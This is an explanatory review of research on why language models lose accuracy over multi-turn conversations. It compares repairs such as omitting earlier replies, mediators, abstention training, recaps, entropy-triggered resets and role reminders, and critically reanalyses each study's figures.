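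Summaries also made the new answers about 25% shorter. In one chat, the user asked for a function that splits a table of texts into segments, then for a different function that splits a single text. With the full history, the model largely reproduced its first program, but with a summary of that program, it wrote the second function. Part of the benefit for Qwen3-4B may simply come from shorter answers being more likely to fit within the output limit. The researchers limited its output to 1,024 tokens, and GPT-5 criticized answers that ended mid-sentence, so anything that shortened the answers helped the model finish them.

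In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original chats, so other models had written most of them. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history. Omitting the replies did relatively better this time, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B it worked better than keeping them.

The researchers also estimated how often earlier replies cause visible harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 examined 729 of GPT-5.2's answers and found errors or unwanted habits carried over from earlier replies in 14.3% of them. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 kept following an earlier answer when the user had asked for something new. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia text or random code of the same length and regenerated the answers. All 96 problems of the three main types disappeared.

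They take this as evidence that the content of the replies matters, not their length. But Haiku checked only for material carried over from earlier answers, and there was almost nothing left to carry over, so the test doesn't show that the new answers were better. In one case, GPT-5.2 responded to the replacement by apologising for its "unrelated garbage text".

Maths problems are a more reliable measure because a program can check the answers. On 103 sharded problems, omitting the model's earlier replies restored part of the lost accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, the earlier replies contained a wrong assumption or a faulty calculation, as with John's tree.

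### A filter that decides when to omit

Because some messages need the earlier replies and others don't, Huang and colleagues trained a small statistical model to choose. For each new message, it estimates the probability P that GPT-5 would prefer the answer written with the full history. It bases the estimate on the turn number, the length of the history, the type of message, and numerical summaries of the message and the conversation. The filter then subtracts a penalty for length:

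score = P − λ × (tokens in the earlier replies ÷ the average number)

The filter keeps the replies if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose λ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 and P is 0.55. If the replies are of average total length, the score is 0.45 and the filter keeps them. If they are three times as long, the score is 0.25 and the filter leaves them out.

With GPT-5.2, the filter achieved over 99% of the performance of always keeping the history, using 87% of the tokens. Its predictions were weak, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1, but a weak predictor can be good enough because keeping the history makes little difference on many turns. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a service can save tokens than that it can reliably detect a harmful reply in advance.

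### One word in place of every reply

Li and colleagues, who reran the sharded tasks in September 2026, edited histories on a larger scale and scored the results with the original tests. In 2,973 finished conversations, they left the user's messages unchanged and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote the last reply again.

The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, or 2.7 points out of 100. In the same study, the five models had lost an average of 18.6 points between the single message and the sharded conversation, so removing their earlier replies recovered about 15% of the gap. The average conceals large differences:

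| Conversations | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.7 | 1.3 to 4.1 |
| Actions (commands to other software) | +22.3 | 18.1 to 26.5 |
| Database queries | +3.6 | −0.7 to 8.0 |
| Code | −13.3 | −18.0 to −8.7 |
| All tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 only | −14.9 | −18.6 to −11.1 |

All five models improved on Actions, but four got worse on Code. An earlier draft of a program may well be useful even if it contains a mistake. The edit also changes the example available for the model to follow. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 models stopped reasoning step by step when the history contained no such reasoning, even when instructed to do so. A history full of "Acknowledged" might similarly encourage short, careless answers, which would make the original replies look more useful than they were.

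Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the input, which could explain the improvement. To test this, Li and colleagues chose ten conversations for each combination of model and task before seeing any results of the length test. They made a second edited version of each conversation, repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations with usable results, the short version raised scores by 6.9 points and the long version by 6.8. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 points, so a large effect of length is unlikely.

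The match is only approximate because the researchers counted words by splitting text at spaces. Code such as "hotels[0].price<=120" counts as one word but consists of several tokens. When they checked the token counts on Qwen3-14B, they found substantial differences.

### Editing one reply at a time

Removing everything does not show which replies caused the harm, so Li and colleagues also replaced one earlier reply at a time. The model then regenerated every later reply in response to the recorded user messages.

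They used only conversations that had gone wrong. On pass/fail tasks, this meant the model had solved the task in a single message but failed it in the conversation. On graded tasks, it meant the model's score had fallen by at least 10 points. From 977 such cases, they selected up to eight for each combination of model and task, 237 in all, before seeing what the edits did.

In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit raised the final score. On average, 31.5% of a conversation's edits raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. The last figure understates the risk because a pass/fail conversation that has already failed can't score any lower. All the harmful edits must therefore come from the 80 conversations with graded scores, so roughly a third of the edits in those conversations lowered the score.

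The 63.7% also needs a control for luck, because each conversation had about six edited versions and a model may succeed on a second attempt without any edit. If each new attempt had a 15% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed in 1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62% of conversations. Results varied even at temperature 0. When the researchers reran the most influential edit from each of 60 conversations two more times, only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect all three times.

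To deal with this problem, the researchers also ran an **unedited replay** for each edit in 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, keeping the original reply and regenerating everything after it. The edited versions scored 8.5 points higher on average (confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Of the 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited replay, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. Editing a reply therefore has a real effect, at least in this model. Across all 237 conversations, the edited versions scored 14.8 points higher than the original recorded results, but part of that gain was probably luck.

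In the same 40 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies raised the score by 35.8 points over an unedited replay. A single edit leaves the other early replies in place, and new replies can repeat the same mistake, which may explain why replacing them all helped so much more. But these conversations were selected failures of one fairly small model, so the result can't be used to predict the effect in an average chat.

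A reply's position barely predicted whether it did harm. The correlation between an edit's effect and its distance from the final message was close to zero, so deleting the oldest or newest replies first would often miss the harmful one.

### When another model wrote the history

The conversation history could do harm because of what it contains or because the model gives special trust to its own words. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (ICLR 2026), Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues changed who wrote the history. They had one model write every reply except the last, and another model finish the conversation. They compared the second model's score with its score when it had written every reply itself.

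The tests covered 72 combinations across nine models, each on 200 conversations from two collections. In CoQA, the user asks ten questions about a passage. In Multi-IF, the user adds requirements over three turns, such as a length limit or a required word, and the model gets credit in the final score only if it has met all of them.

The switch changed scores by −8 to +13 percentage points on Multi-IF, and by about 4 points in either direction on CoQA. The change was statistically significant in 18 of the 72 combinations on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark, so the effect is real, but it was not clear in most combinations.

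GPT-5 nano, the weakest model on CoQA, scored 6 to 13 points higher on Multi-IF when any of the other models had started the conversation than when it had started the conversation itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nearly 8 points when GPT-5 nano had started the conversation. The quality of the earlier replies evidently matters, whichever model wrote them. Part of GPT-5 nano's gain may come from the scoring, though, because the score also reflects how well the first model handled the early requirements.

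On CoQA, the passage stays in the context, so it is always available to the last model. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models' answers are sometimes kept consistent with the earlier answers instead of being based on the passage. Anyone testing a service that changes models during a session should therefore record which model wrote each reply.

Evidence is mixed on whether models give more weight to their own words than to other text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often leave an error in their own output that they would correct if it came from another source. It measures this "blind spot" at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" made models more likely to correct themselves, so they were able to correct such errors but had not done so.

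A newer experiment, *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), changed only the stated author of an answer. Models rated an answer as slightly more reliable when the prompt described it as their own, by 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they corrected every wrong answer regardless of the stated author, so a difference might still appear with harder errors. Even so, labeling an answer as the model's own is unlikely to be the main cause of the feedback loop.

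### Why the average effect is small

When Li and colleagues replaced all the model's earlier replies, 303 of the 595 failed conversations succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 successful ones failed. The outcome changed in 498 conversations (26%), but the changes largely cancelled out, leaving a net gain of only 108 (5.6%). Some of these outcomes would also have changed in an unedited replay.

The balance depends on how often the model was failing to begin with. If f is the share of conversations that fail, and the two rates above stay the same, the net gain from removing the history is

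0.51 × f − 0.15 × (1 − f)

Removing the replies has no net effect when f, the share of conversations that fail, is about 0.22. It raises the success rate by about 11 percentage points if 40% of conversations fail, but lowers it by about 8 if only 10% fail. The rates differ by task and model, so this threshold will not apply everywhere. Still, removing earlier replies can rescue many bad conversations and be a poor default for a model that usually succeeds.

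The 63.7% is the share of known failures in which the best of several edits helped, whereas the 2.7 points is the average effect of one crude edit on all conversations, including those that were going well. Together, these results suggest that the model's earlier replies are an important cause of some failures but not of most of the loss in sharded conversations.

To find out whether the model's earlier replies caused a particular failure, such as the hotel at the top of Alfama at turn 26, a tester can generate that reply 20 times from the original context and 20 times with neutral text in place of the earlier replies. If the hotel appears 16 times in the first set and twice in the second, the earlier replies are a likely cause. If it appears about equally often in both, the tester should look for another cause. The user's messages have to contain everything the model needs, because otherwise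 replacing the replies also removes necessary facts.

Editing the history is riskier when the model has acted outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that fill in a plan by calling software tools. They stopped 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With the history unedited, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. Accuracy fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan. It rose to 66% when they left the error visible and added a note with the correct value, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

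Much of that gain is unsurprising because the note supplied the answer. The loss after the rewrite matters more to anyone who edits conversation histories. If the Lisbon assistant has already booked the hotel in Alfama, deleting the reply that mentions the booking doesn't cancel it, and may leave the model with no record of a booking to cancel.

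## Are missing information and training the cause?

A model's earlier replies can mislead it, but that doesn't explain why it wrote them. Suppose the Lisbon user opens with "Plan a week in Lisbon for my father and me." The model can ask about budget and walking, or it can write a seven-day plan full of guesses. Laban and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's habits, especially answering too early. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer.

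### Four habits in the conversation logs

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in the logs of their 2025 experiment. They first grouped the sharded conversations by how far along the model first attempted a complete answer. The table gives the average score of the 15 models on Code and Math. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer from the first turn, so early and late attempts could not be compared.

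| First attempt at an answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

The paper says every model did better when it answered later, but its figures include exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when it answered in the fourth fifth of the conversation and 50.2 when it answered in the last fifth.

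These figures don't show that early answers cause failures, because the models chose when to answer and may have answered early on different problems from the ones they answered late. The stopping rule could also produce part of the pattern. A conversation ends at the first correct answer, so if the researchers counted only the turns that took place, a correct first attempt always falls in the last fifth of the conversation, even at turn 2.

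*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports a similar analysis of eleven models that answer questions about images. Accuracy rose from 38.8% for the earliest fifth of first answers to 47.3% for the fourth fifth, then fell to 40.3% for the latest fifth. The paper notes that later answers in a text conversation are also better informed, and that a causal test would have to make the model commit to an answer at a fixed turn.

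The second habit is that answers grow as the model revises them. Final attempts in sharded conversations were 20 to 300% longer than answers to single messages. Even correct Python functions averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 in FULL, and correct database queries averaged 129, compared with 113. Laban and colleagues think models build on their old attempts and fail to remove assumptions the user has since contradicted.

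They also found that models neglect the middle turns. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents at every turn, and the citations show which ones the model used. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from the latest turn, 13% to those from the first, and 8% each to those from the second and third. An even split would be about 12% per turn, so the models most clearly favored the latest documents. The shares also depend on how many documents arrived at each turn, which varied.

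Finally, longer replies were associated with lower scores overall. For each model and instruction, the researchers sorted the ten runs by average reply length. Scores averaged 40.7 in the two runs with the shortest replies and 35.6 in the two with the longest. Scores for database queries fell from 43.8 to 31.3, but scores for Actions rose from 41.5 to 50.8. This comparison is stronger than the timing comparison because it holds the model and task constant. However, conversations that go wrong continue for more turns, and later attempts tend to be longer, so long replies may partly result from failure.

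The researchers suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. This could explain why reasoning didn't protect o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose replies averaged 33% longer than the other models' replies.

### What the user means and what the model infers

Liu and colleagues regard early guesses as a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness. They think problems start when the model fills in missing details with what an average user would want and then misreads the next message. For example, if the user adds a fact without commenting on the previous answer, the model may assume she approved of it.

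They divide performance into two parts, inferring the user's intent and executing the task:

P(reply | conversation) = sum over possible intents of P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

Suppose the Lisbon user writes "Somewhere quieter, please" after the model has suggested both a hotel and a restaurant. She means the hotel. If the model gives that reading a probability of 0.6 and can find a quiet hotel 95% of the time, its chance of a good reply is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Had she written "a quieter hotel", the probability of the correct reading would be close to 1, and the chance of a good reply would be close to 0.95.

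Liu and colleagues argue that execution stays about as good in a conversation as in a single message, so the loss must come from inference. They add that scale alone cannot close the gap, because a larger model can't recover what the user left out of the conversation and only models the average user more accurately.

Their remedy is a **mediator**, a second model that reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one explicit instruction, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules. Another model writes these rules after comparing failed sharded conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. Five examples per task were enough to produce the rules, and the researchers left those examples out of the test.

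They tested the system on the four pass/fail tasks from the sharded experiment, with the pieces in a logical order and five runs per instruction. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model and condition | Code | Database | Actions | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, FULL | 74.2 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, sharded | 51.4 | 52.5 | 45.5 | 64.9 | 53.6 |
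| GPT-4o-mini, with mediator | 66.9 | 65.3 | 85.7 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2, FULL | 83.2 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2, sharded | 39.4 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2, with mediator | 69.1 | 64.5 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning), FULL | 98.3 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning), sharded | 78.4 | 43.6 | 42.3 | 78.8 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning), with mediator | 86.1 | 67.3 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 81.9 |

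The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's FULL average, but the four task scores average 91.1.

The mediator recovered 57 to 62% of the gap between the sharded and FULL scores, with the largest gains on Actions. The models also became more consistent. For pass/fail tasks, the paper's reliability score is the share of instructions on which all five runs had the same outcome. This score rose from 54% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini.

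### By the last turn nothing is missing

Missing information can't explain the final failures in these tests, because the user has revealed every piece by the last turn and models lose little when they get the same pieces in one list. Liu and colleagues accept that the model usually has the facts, but say it is unclear to the model how the user wants them applied. They also tried a summary of the conversation and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user. The summary raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 53.6 to only 54.7, and Mem0 raised it to only 56.5, so forgotten facts are unlikely to be the main problem.

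A narrower claim remains, that the model has all the information but misunderstands what the user means by it. The argument about scale doesn't apply here, because a better model might well learn to interpret the same words correctly.

Liu and colleagues also misstate the evidence for a fixed limit when they report that performance falls by a nearly constant 60% or so across models of different sizes. In the results they reanalysed, models kept about 60% of their performance, and individual models lost between 34% and 50%. Similar losses among models from one period don't rule out smaller losses in later models, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost less than GPT-4o in the rerun by Li's team.

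The formula assumes part of the conclusion because it treats the reply as independent of the rest of the conversation once the model knows what the user wants. It therefore cannot represent a case where the model understands the request but copies an error from its previous answer.

Laban and colleagues tested something close to this by ending a sharded conversation with a message that told the model its earlier answers were wrong, listed all the pieces again and asked for another try. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 50.4 to 66.5 and GPT-4o's from 59.1 to 76.6. When given the same kind of list without the preceding conversation, the models scored 84.4 and 90.9. The user's intent was equally clear in both cases, so misread intent can't explain the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points. Something else in the conversation must have interfered, most likely the model's earlier replies.

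A newer control experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) supports this. Şenol gave models the same user messages from 48 sharded maths problems, with or without the models' own replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 43 problems from the user's messages alone but only 33 with its replies included. Mistral-7B solved 17 without its replies and 3 with them. The user's wording was the same in both conditions, so its vagueness alone can't explain the difference, although the replies may have led the models to misread it.

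Each reply had to give an answer or request more information. With its own earlier replies in the context, Mistral-7B tended to keep requesting information after the user had supplied everything, which doesn't fit the pattern of early guessing. So a model can also carry over a habit of waiting from its earlier replies when it no longer has a reason to wait.

The mediator's success doesn't settle the question, because the mediator changes several things at once. It gathers the facts into one message, interprets them and keeps the earlier replies away from the assistant. One published example of its rules tells it to ignore the AI's responses. A fair control would copy the user's messages into a list without interpreting them. Laban and colleagues' single-message list is close to this, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 with it, about 10 points more than Liu and colleagues obtained with the mediator.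 The comparison is reasonable because the FULL scores in the two studies were almost the same. On these tasks, interpreting the user's messages seems to add little beyond collecting them.

The mediator might be more useful with real people, who omit facts and phrase things in their own way. The sharded test can't show this because one program plays every user.

### Why training might favour an early guess

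Developers usually train a model to be helpful by having people, or another model, compare possible replies to a message. If the raters judge each reply without seeing what follows, a provisional plan for Lisbon can look more helpful than a question about the budget, even though the plan may need twenty corrections later.

A second kind of training rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. The model usually gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Since nearly every training problem states all the information needed to solve it, asking a question never earns a reward.

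A common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of replies to each problem and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model writes eight replies, of which four are correct, three are wrong and one is a question. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct reply has an advantage of 1, while the three wrong answers and the question each have an advantage of −1. Penalizing the question is reasonable when the problem is complete, but the model may also learn to avoid asking questions when information is missing.

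In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on two small Qwen2.5 models. Standard training of this kind made the models more likely to answer incomplete problems directly. The researchers then removed one or two conditions from some training problems and rewarded any response to those problems, such as a question or a refusal, that did not commit to a single answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on sharded maths problems.

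| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.0 | 35.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | 26.1 | 47.2 |
| The same, plus reward for holding back on incomplete problems | 32.8 | 55.4 |

Rewarding only correct answers still improved accuracy in conversation, so the models' improvement at maths must have outweighed any harm from more frequent guessing. The extra reward added another 7 to 8 points. This supports the training explanation, though less strongly than the paper's reported gain of 75% suggests. That figure seems to be relative to the models before any further training, whereas the average gain over standard training was about 22%.

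These experiments used small models and one type of reward. They show that training can change how often a model guesses, but not why any particular commercial model guesses.

### Models that learn to wait or ask

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues (a different Li) trained models on whole conversations. Some conversations ended before the user had supplied all the necessary information, and in those the model earned a reward for writing "Abstain". The table shows how much the results for Qwen3-1.7B depended on the training mixture. The middle column gives the sharded score as a percentage of the CONCAT score, and the last gives the percentage of unsolvable conversations in which the model abstained.

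| Training conversations that reward abstaining | Performance kept | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Training on whole conversations helped even without a reward for abstaining, although it made the model slightly more likely to guess. Including a small share of conversations that rewarded abstaining helped further, but a large share taught the model to abstain when it could have answered.

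Willingness to wait isn't enough by itself. When the same researchers had Qwen3-8B imitate conversations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, its rate of correct abstention rose from 33.5% to 49.0%, but the share of its performance it kept barely changed, from 62.6% to 62.7%. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B's sharded score from 52.8 to 66.1 without rewarding questions, by training it to reply more as it would if its own earlier replies weren't in the context.

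Training changes many things about a model, so controlling when it asks questions is a more direct test. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, using four open models and 423 conversations about maths, code and captions. At chosen turns, they added an instruction that made the model ask one question, and a simulated user answered it using facts due to be revealed in later turns. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended correctly.

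| When the model had to ask | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76 | 60 | 51 | 81 |
| At random turns | 51 | 54 | 30 | 58 |
| While a necessary fact was missing | 72 | 68 | 66 | 86 |
| Until the user had nothing left to add | 82 | 72 | 75 | 92 |

Without the instruction, the models answered too early in 92 to 99% of conversations. Preventing every early answer improved three models by 5 to 15 points and made Qwen 4 points worse. The researchers also tried an imperfect detector of missing facts, which let some early answers through. Conversations with an early answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, within 4 points for every model, because the models usually revised their answers when more facts arrived.

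This is evidence against early answering as the main cause, at least in these small models. But asking until the user had nothing left to add gave better results than stopping once the necessary facts were known. The extra questions may have kept more attempted answers out of the history, or the additional facts may have helped. In real use, a model can't know how many facts the user still has in mind.

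Questions also take up the user's time. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), models trained to ask questions recovered 6 to 17 percentage points more of what simulated users wanted, after adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the exchange. One of the four differences was not statistically significant. When the number of questions was fixed, the trained models' conversations were still 190 to 368 words longer.

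### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The two accounts make different predictions about what happens after a wrong early answer. A tester could prepare three versions of the same conversation, all with the same facts:

- **A:** the model has given a wrong early answer, and the user just adds the next fact.
- **B:** the model has given the same wrong answer, and the user adds the fact and says that the answer is wrong.
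- **C:** a neutral acknowledgement replaces the wrong answer, and the user just adds the fact.

If the model had merely taken the user's silence as approval, B should score about as well as C. If it relies on its old answer even when it knows that the user has rejected it, B should stay close to A. The share of the harm due to misreading is roughly

(B − A) ÷ (C − A)

If a model scored 55 in the sharded conversation, 70 after the final reminder and 85 with the single-message list, the reminder would have recovered 15 of the 30 lost points, or half. The same calculation with Laban and colleagues' scores gives 47% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for GPT-4o. These percentages are probably too high as estimates of the share of the loss caused by misreading, because the reminder also repeated every fact and gave the model another attempt.

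A second experiment would test early answering itself. The tester would randomly assign the turn at which the model must first give a complete answer, keep the facts in the same order, and score only the last reply. If early answers do lasting harm, the final score should rise as the assigned turn gets later.

Testing the claim about individual users requires people or simulators who mean different things by the same words. One Lisbon user might move on to restaurants because she likes the hotel, and another because she has given up on getting a better one. A mediator that has learned a user's habits from earlier sessions should beat both a plain list of her messages and a mediator that has learned someone else's habits.

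## Comparing the repairs

Repairs for long conversations range from one extra message to retraining the model. Researchers report the benefits in different ways: as points gained, as a percentage of the old score, or as the part of its single-message performance that a model keeps. A common scale makes them easier to compare:

share of the gap recovered = (repaired score − long-conversation score) ÷ (single-message score − long-conversation score)

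A repair that changes nothing scores 0%, one that makes the conversation as good as a single message scores 100%, and a harmful one scores below 0%. A score above 100% usually means the repair also improved something else, such as the format of the answers. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. If a model loses only 2 points in conversation, a one-point gain by chance looks like a 50% recovery.

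### Repeating what the user said

Laban and colleagues tried two simple repairs on their four pass/fail tasks. A **recap** is a closing message that lists every piece again. A **snowball** repeats all the user's earlier messages along with the new one at every turn.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single message (FULL) | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Sharded conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| With a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
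| With a snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Share recovered by the recap | 44% | 52% |
| Share recovered by the snowball | 31% | 18% |

For GPT-4o, the recap recovers 52% of the loss ((76.6 − 59.1) ÷ (93.0 − 59.1) = 17.5 ÷ 33.9). The paper says snowballing recovers 15 to 20%, which fits GPT-4o but understates the result for GPT-4o-mini.

The recap does better, but a live service can't use it as tested because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. The Lisbon user may ask for the finished plan at turn 20, then mention at turn 21 that her father needs a lift in the hotel. Recapping at every turn to be safe is the same as using the snowball method. A workable compromise is to recap whenever the user asks for a complete result, such as a full itinerary.

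A snowball also makes the context much longer. At 40 tokens per message, the Lisbon user writes 1,200 tokens in thirty turns. If each message repeats all the earlier ones, the total is 40 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 18,600 tokens. The model also still reads the answers it gave when it had only part of the information.

### Setting the temperature to zero

Since unreliability rises so much in conversation, one possible repair is to remove the randomness by lowering the **temperature**, the setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Laban and colleagues ran 40 tasks 20 times each at different temperatures for both the tested model and the simulated user. The table shows how unreliability changed when they lowered the tested model's temperature from 1 to 0.

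| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | 16.0 → 6.8 | 17.8 → 2.8 |
| CONCAT | 20.2 → 9.5 | 20.2 → 5.8 |
| Sharded, simulated user at temperature 1 | 49.8 → 51.0 | 41.0 → 31.8 |
| Sharded, simulated user at temperature 0 | 38.5 → 30.5 | 35.8 → 29.7 |

Even with both at zero, unreliability stayed near 30 points. All 40 tasks were pass/fail, so about 12 of them still had several successes and several failures in 20 runs.

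The remaining variation comes from rounding differences in the hardware, which can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens ranks first. This seldom matters much in a single reply, but in a conversation one different word at turn 1 can change which fact the simulated user reveals next, so every later reply starts from a different context. Even without this variation, lowering the temperature would be a poor repair if it only made a model give the same wrong answer every time.

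### Starting a new chat with a summary

When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to write "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far" and take the result to a new chat. The Decoder repeats the advice in its report on newer models. The new chat contains the user's requirements but none of the model's earlier attempts.

CONCAT shows what the procedure could achieve with a perfect summary, recovering 94% of the gap for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers did not test the procedure, and a real summary will do worse because it is written by the same model that lost track of the conversation. The mediator's rewritten instructions recovered 57 to 62% of the gap on the same four tasks.

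The main drawback is the time it takes the user, who has to notice that the conversation has gone wrong, ask for the summary and check it. The summary typically fails by omitting a requirement or by listing one of the model's guesses as a requirement. If the model once assumed that the Lisbon travellers would rent a car, the list may include "you are renting a car". It helps to ask only for what the user said, and to list separately anything that already exists outside the chat, such as a hotel booking.

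### Automatic resets when uncertainty rises

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the new chat. Their system watches how uncertain the model is about each token it writes. The measure is **entropy**:

H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the model gives one token 0.9 and another 0.1, H is 0.33. At 0.5 each, H is 0.69. ERGO averages H over all the tokens in a reply and compares the average with that of the previous reply. If it has risen by more than a set threshold, 0.3 for GPT-4o, the system does three things:

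1. It asks the model to rewrite all the user's messages as one prompt.
2. It sends that prompt to a fresh copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation.
3. It continues the conversation from the new prompt and the new reply.

Khalid and colleagues tested five models on five of the sharded tasks, leaving out summaries. GPT-4o rose from 51.4 to 75.6, closing 87% of the gap to its single-message score of 79.2. GPT-4o-mini rose from 44.3 to 71.8, closing 93% of the gap to its single-message score of 73.8. The paper labels the single-message condition FULL, but it is the list of pieces that Laban and colleagues call CONCAT.

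These shares are probably too high. GPT-4o triggered about one reset for every 51 pieces of information, and a task had about six pieces, so at most about 12% of its conversations could have included a reset. Even if every reset had turned a certain failure into a success, the average would have risen by only 12 points, but it rose by 24. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives a maximum rise of about 21 points, but the actual rise was 27.5.

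Something besides the resets must have raised the scores. The most likely explanation is that Khalid and colleagues took the comparison scores from Laban and colleagues' paper and ran only the ERGO condition themselves, so any difference in the questions or the simulation would look like a benefit of ERGO. Llama 3.1 8B's results on Code also support this explanation. It scored 52.0 with ERGO but only 21.2 when it received everything in one message, and a repair that only restores single-message conditions should not more than double the single-message score.

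Comparing ways of timing the resets gives better evidence. With Llama 3.1 8B on database queries, resets triggered by entropy raised the score by 40 points, and resets after every fifth piece raised it by 26. On Actions, the gains were 12.5 points with entropy, 8.5 with regular resets and 4.5 with random ones. The timing seems to matter, although each task had only 50 questions and entropy triggered more than twice as many resets on database queries as the regular schedule did. Resetting at every rise in entropy did no better than using the chosen threshold.

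Each reset requires two extra calls to the model, and the software needs access to token probabilities. OpenAI's interface gave the researchers probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. The rewritten prompt also leaves out the model's replies, so a message like "Book the second one" loses its meaning. Long material is hard to rewrite accurately. On table captions, Llama's score fell from 13.3 to 12.3. Because a rise in uncertainty triggers the reset, the method also misses mistakes the model makes confidently, such as recommending the hotel at the top of Alfama.

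### Reminders of the role

A reminder repeats an instruction near the end of the context. Leins and colleagues had four models play students with ADHD to test when to send a reminder and what it should contain. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages. Four language models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 after every fourth message. Some conversations received a reminder after messages 8, 16 and 24. In others, the software sent one only if the rating had moved at least about 4.3 points from the first measurement. Each reminder stayed in the context for one reply.

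| What the model received | When | First rating | Last rating | Share of the drop prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder of the role | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 20% |
| A two-sentence reminder of the role | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 20% |
| The full role description | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 34% |
| The full role description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 33% |
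| A correction of the behaviour that had slipped | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 61% |

The last column compares each drop with the 19.9-point drop in conversations without reminders. Each drop is measured from the model's own behaviour at the start, not from a short control conversation, so the column does not show a share of the gap. Leins and colleagues report an 87% reduction for specific corrections, which is higher than 61% because it covers only the rate of decline after message 8, when reminders could begin to have an effect.

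Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. The drift rule typically sent four or five general reminders, while the schedule sent three. Measuring drift seems more useful for deciding what to say than when to say it. That conclusion is less certain, because the researchers never tried specific corrections on a fixed schedule and based those corrections on the same questionnaire that produced the ratings.

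Reminders also wear off quickly. On the fixed schedule, ratings fell by about five points from one measurement to the next when no reminder came between them, and hardly changed when one did. The average without reminders includes the steep early drop, which exaggerates the difference.

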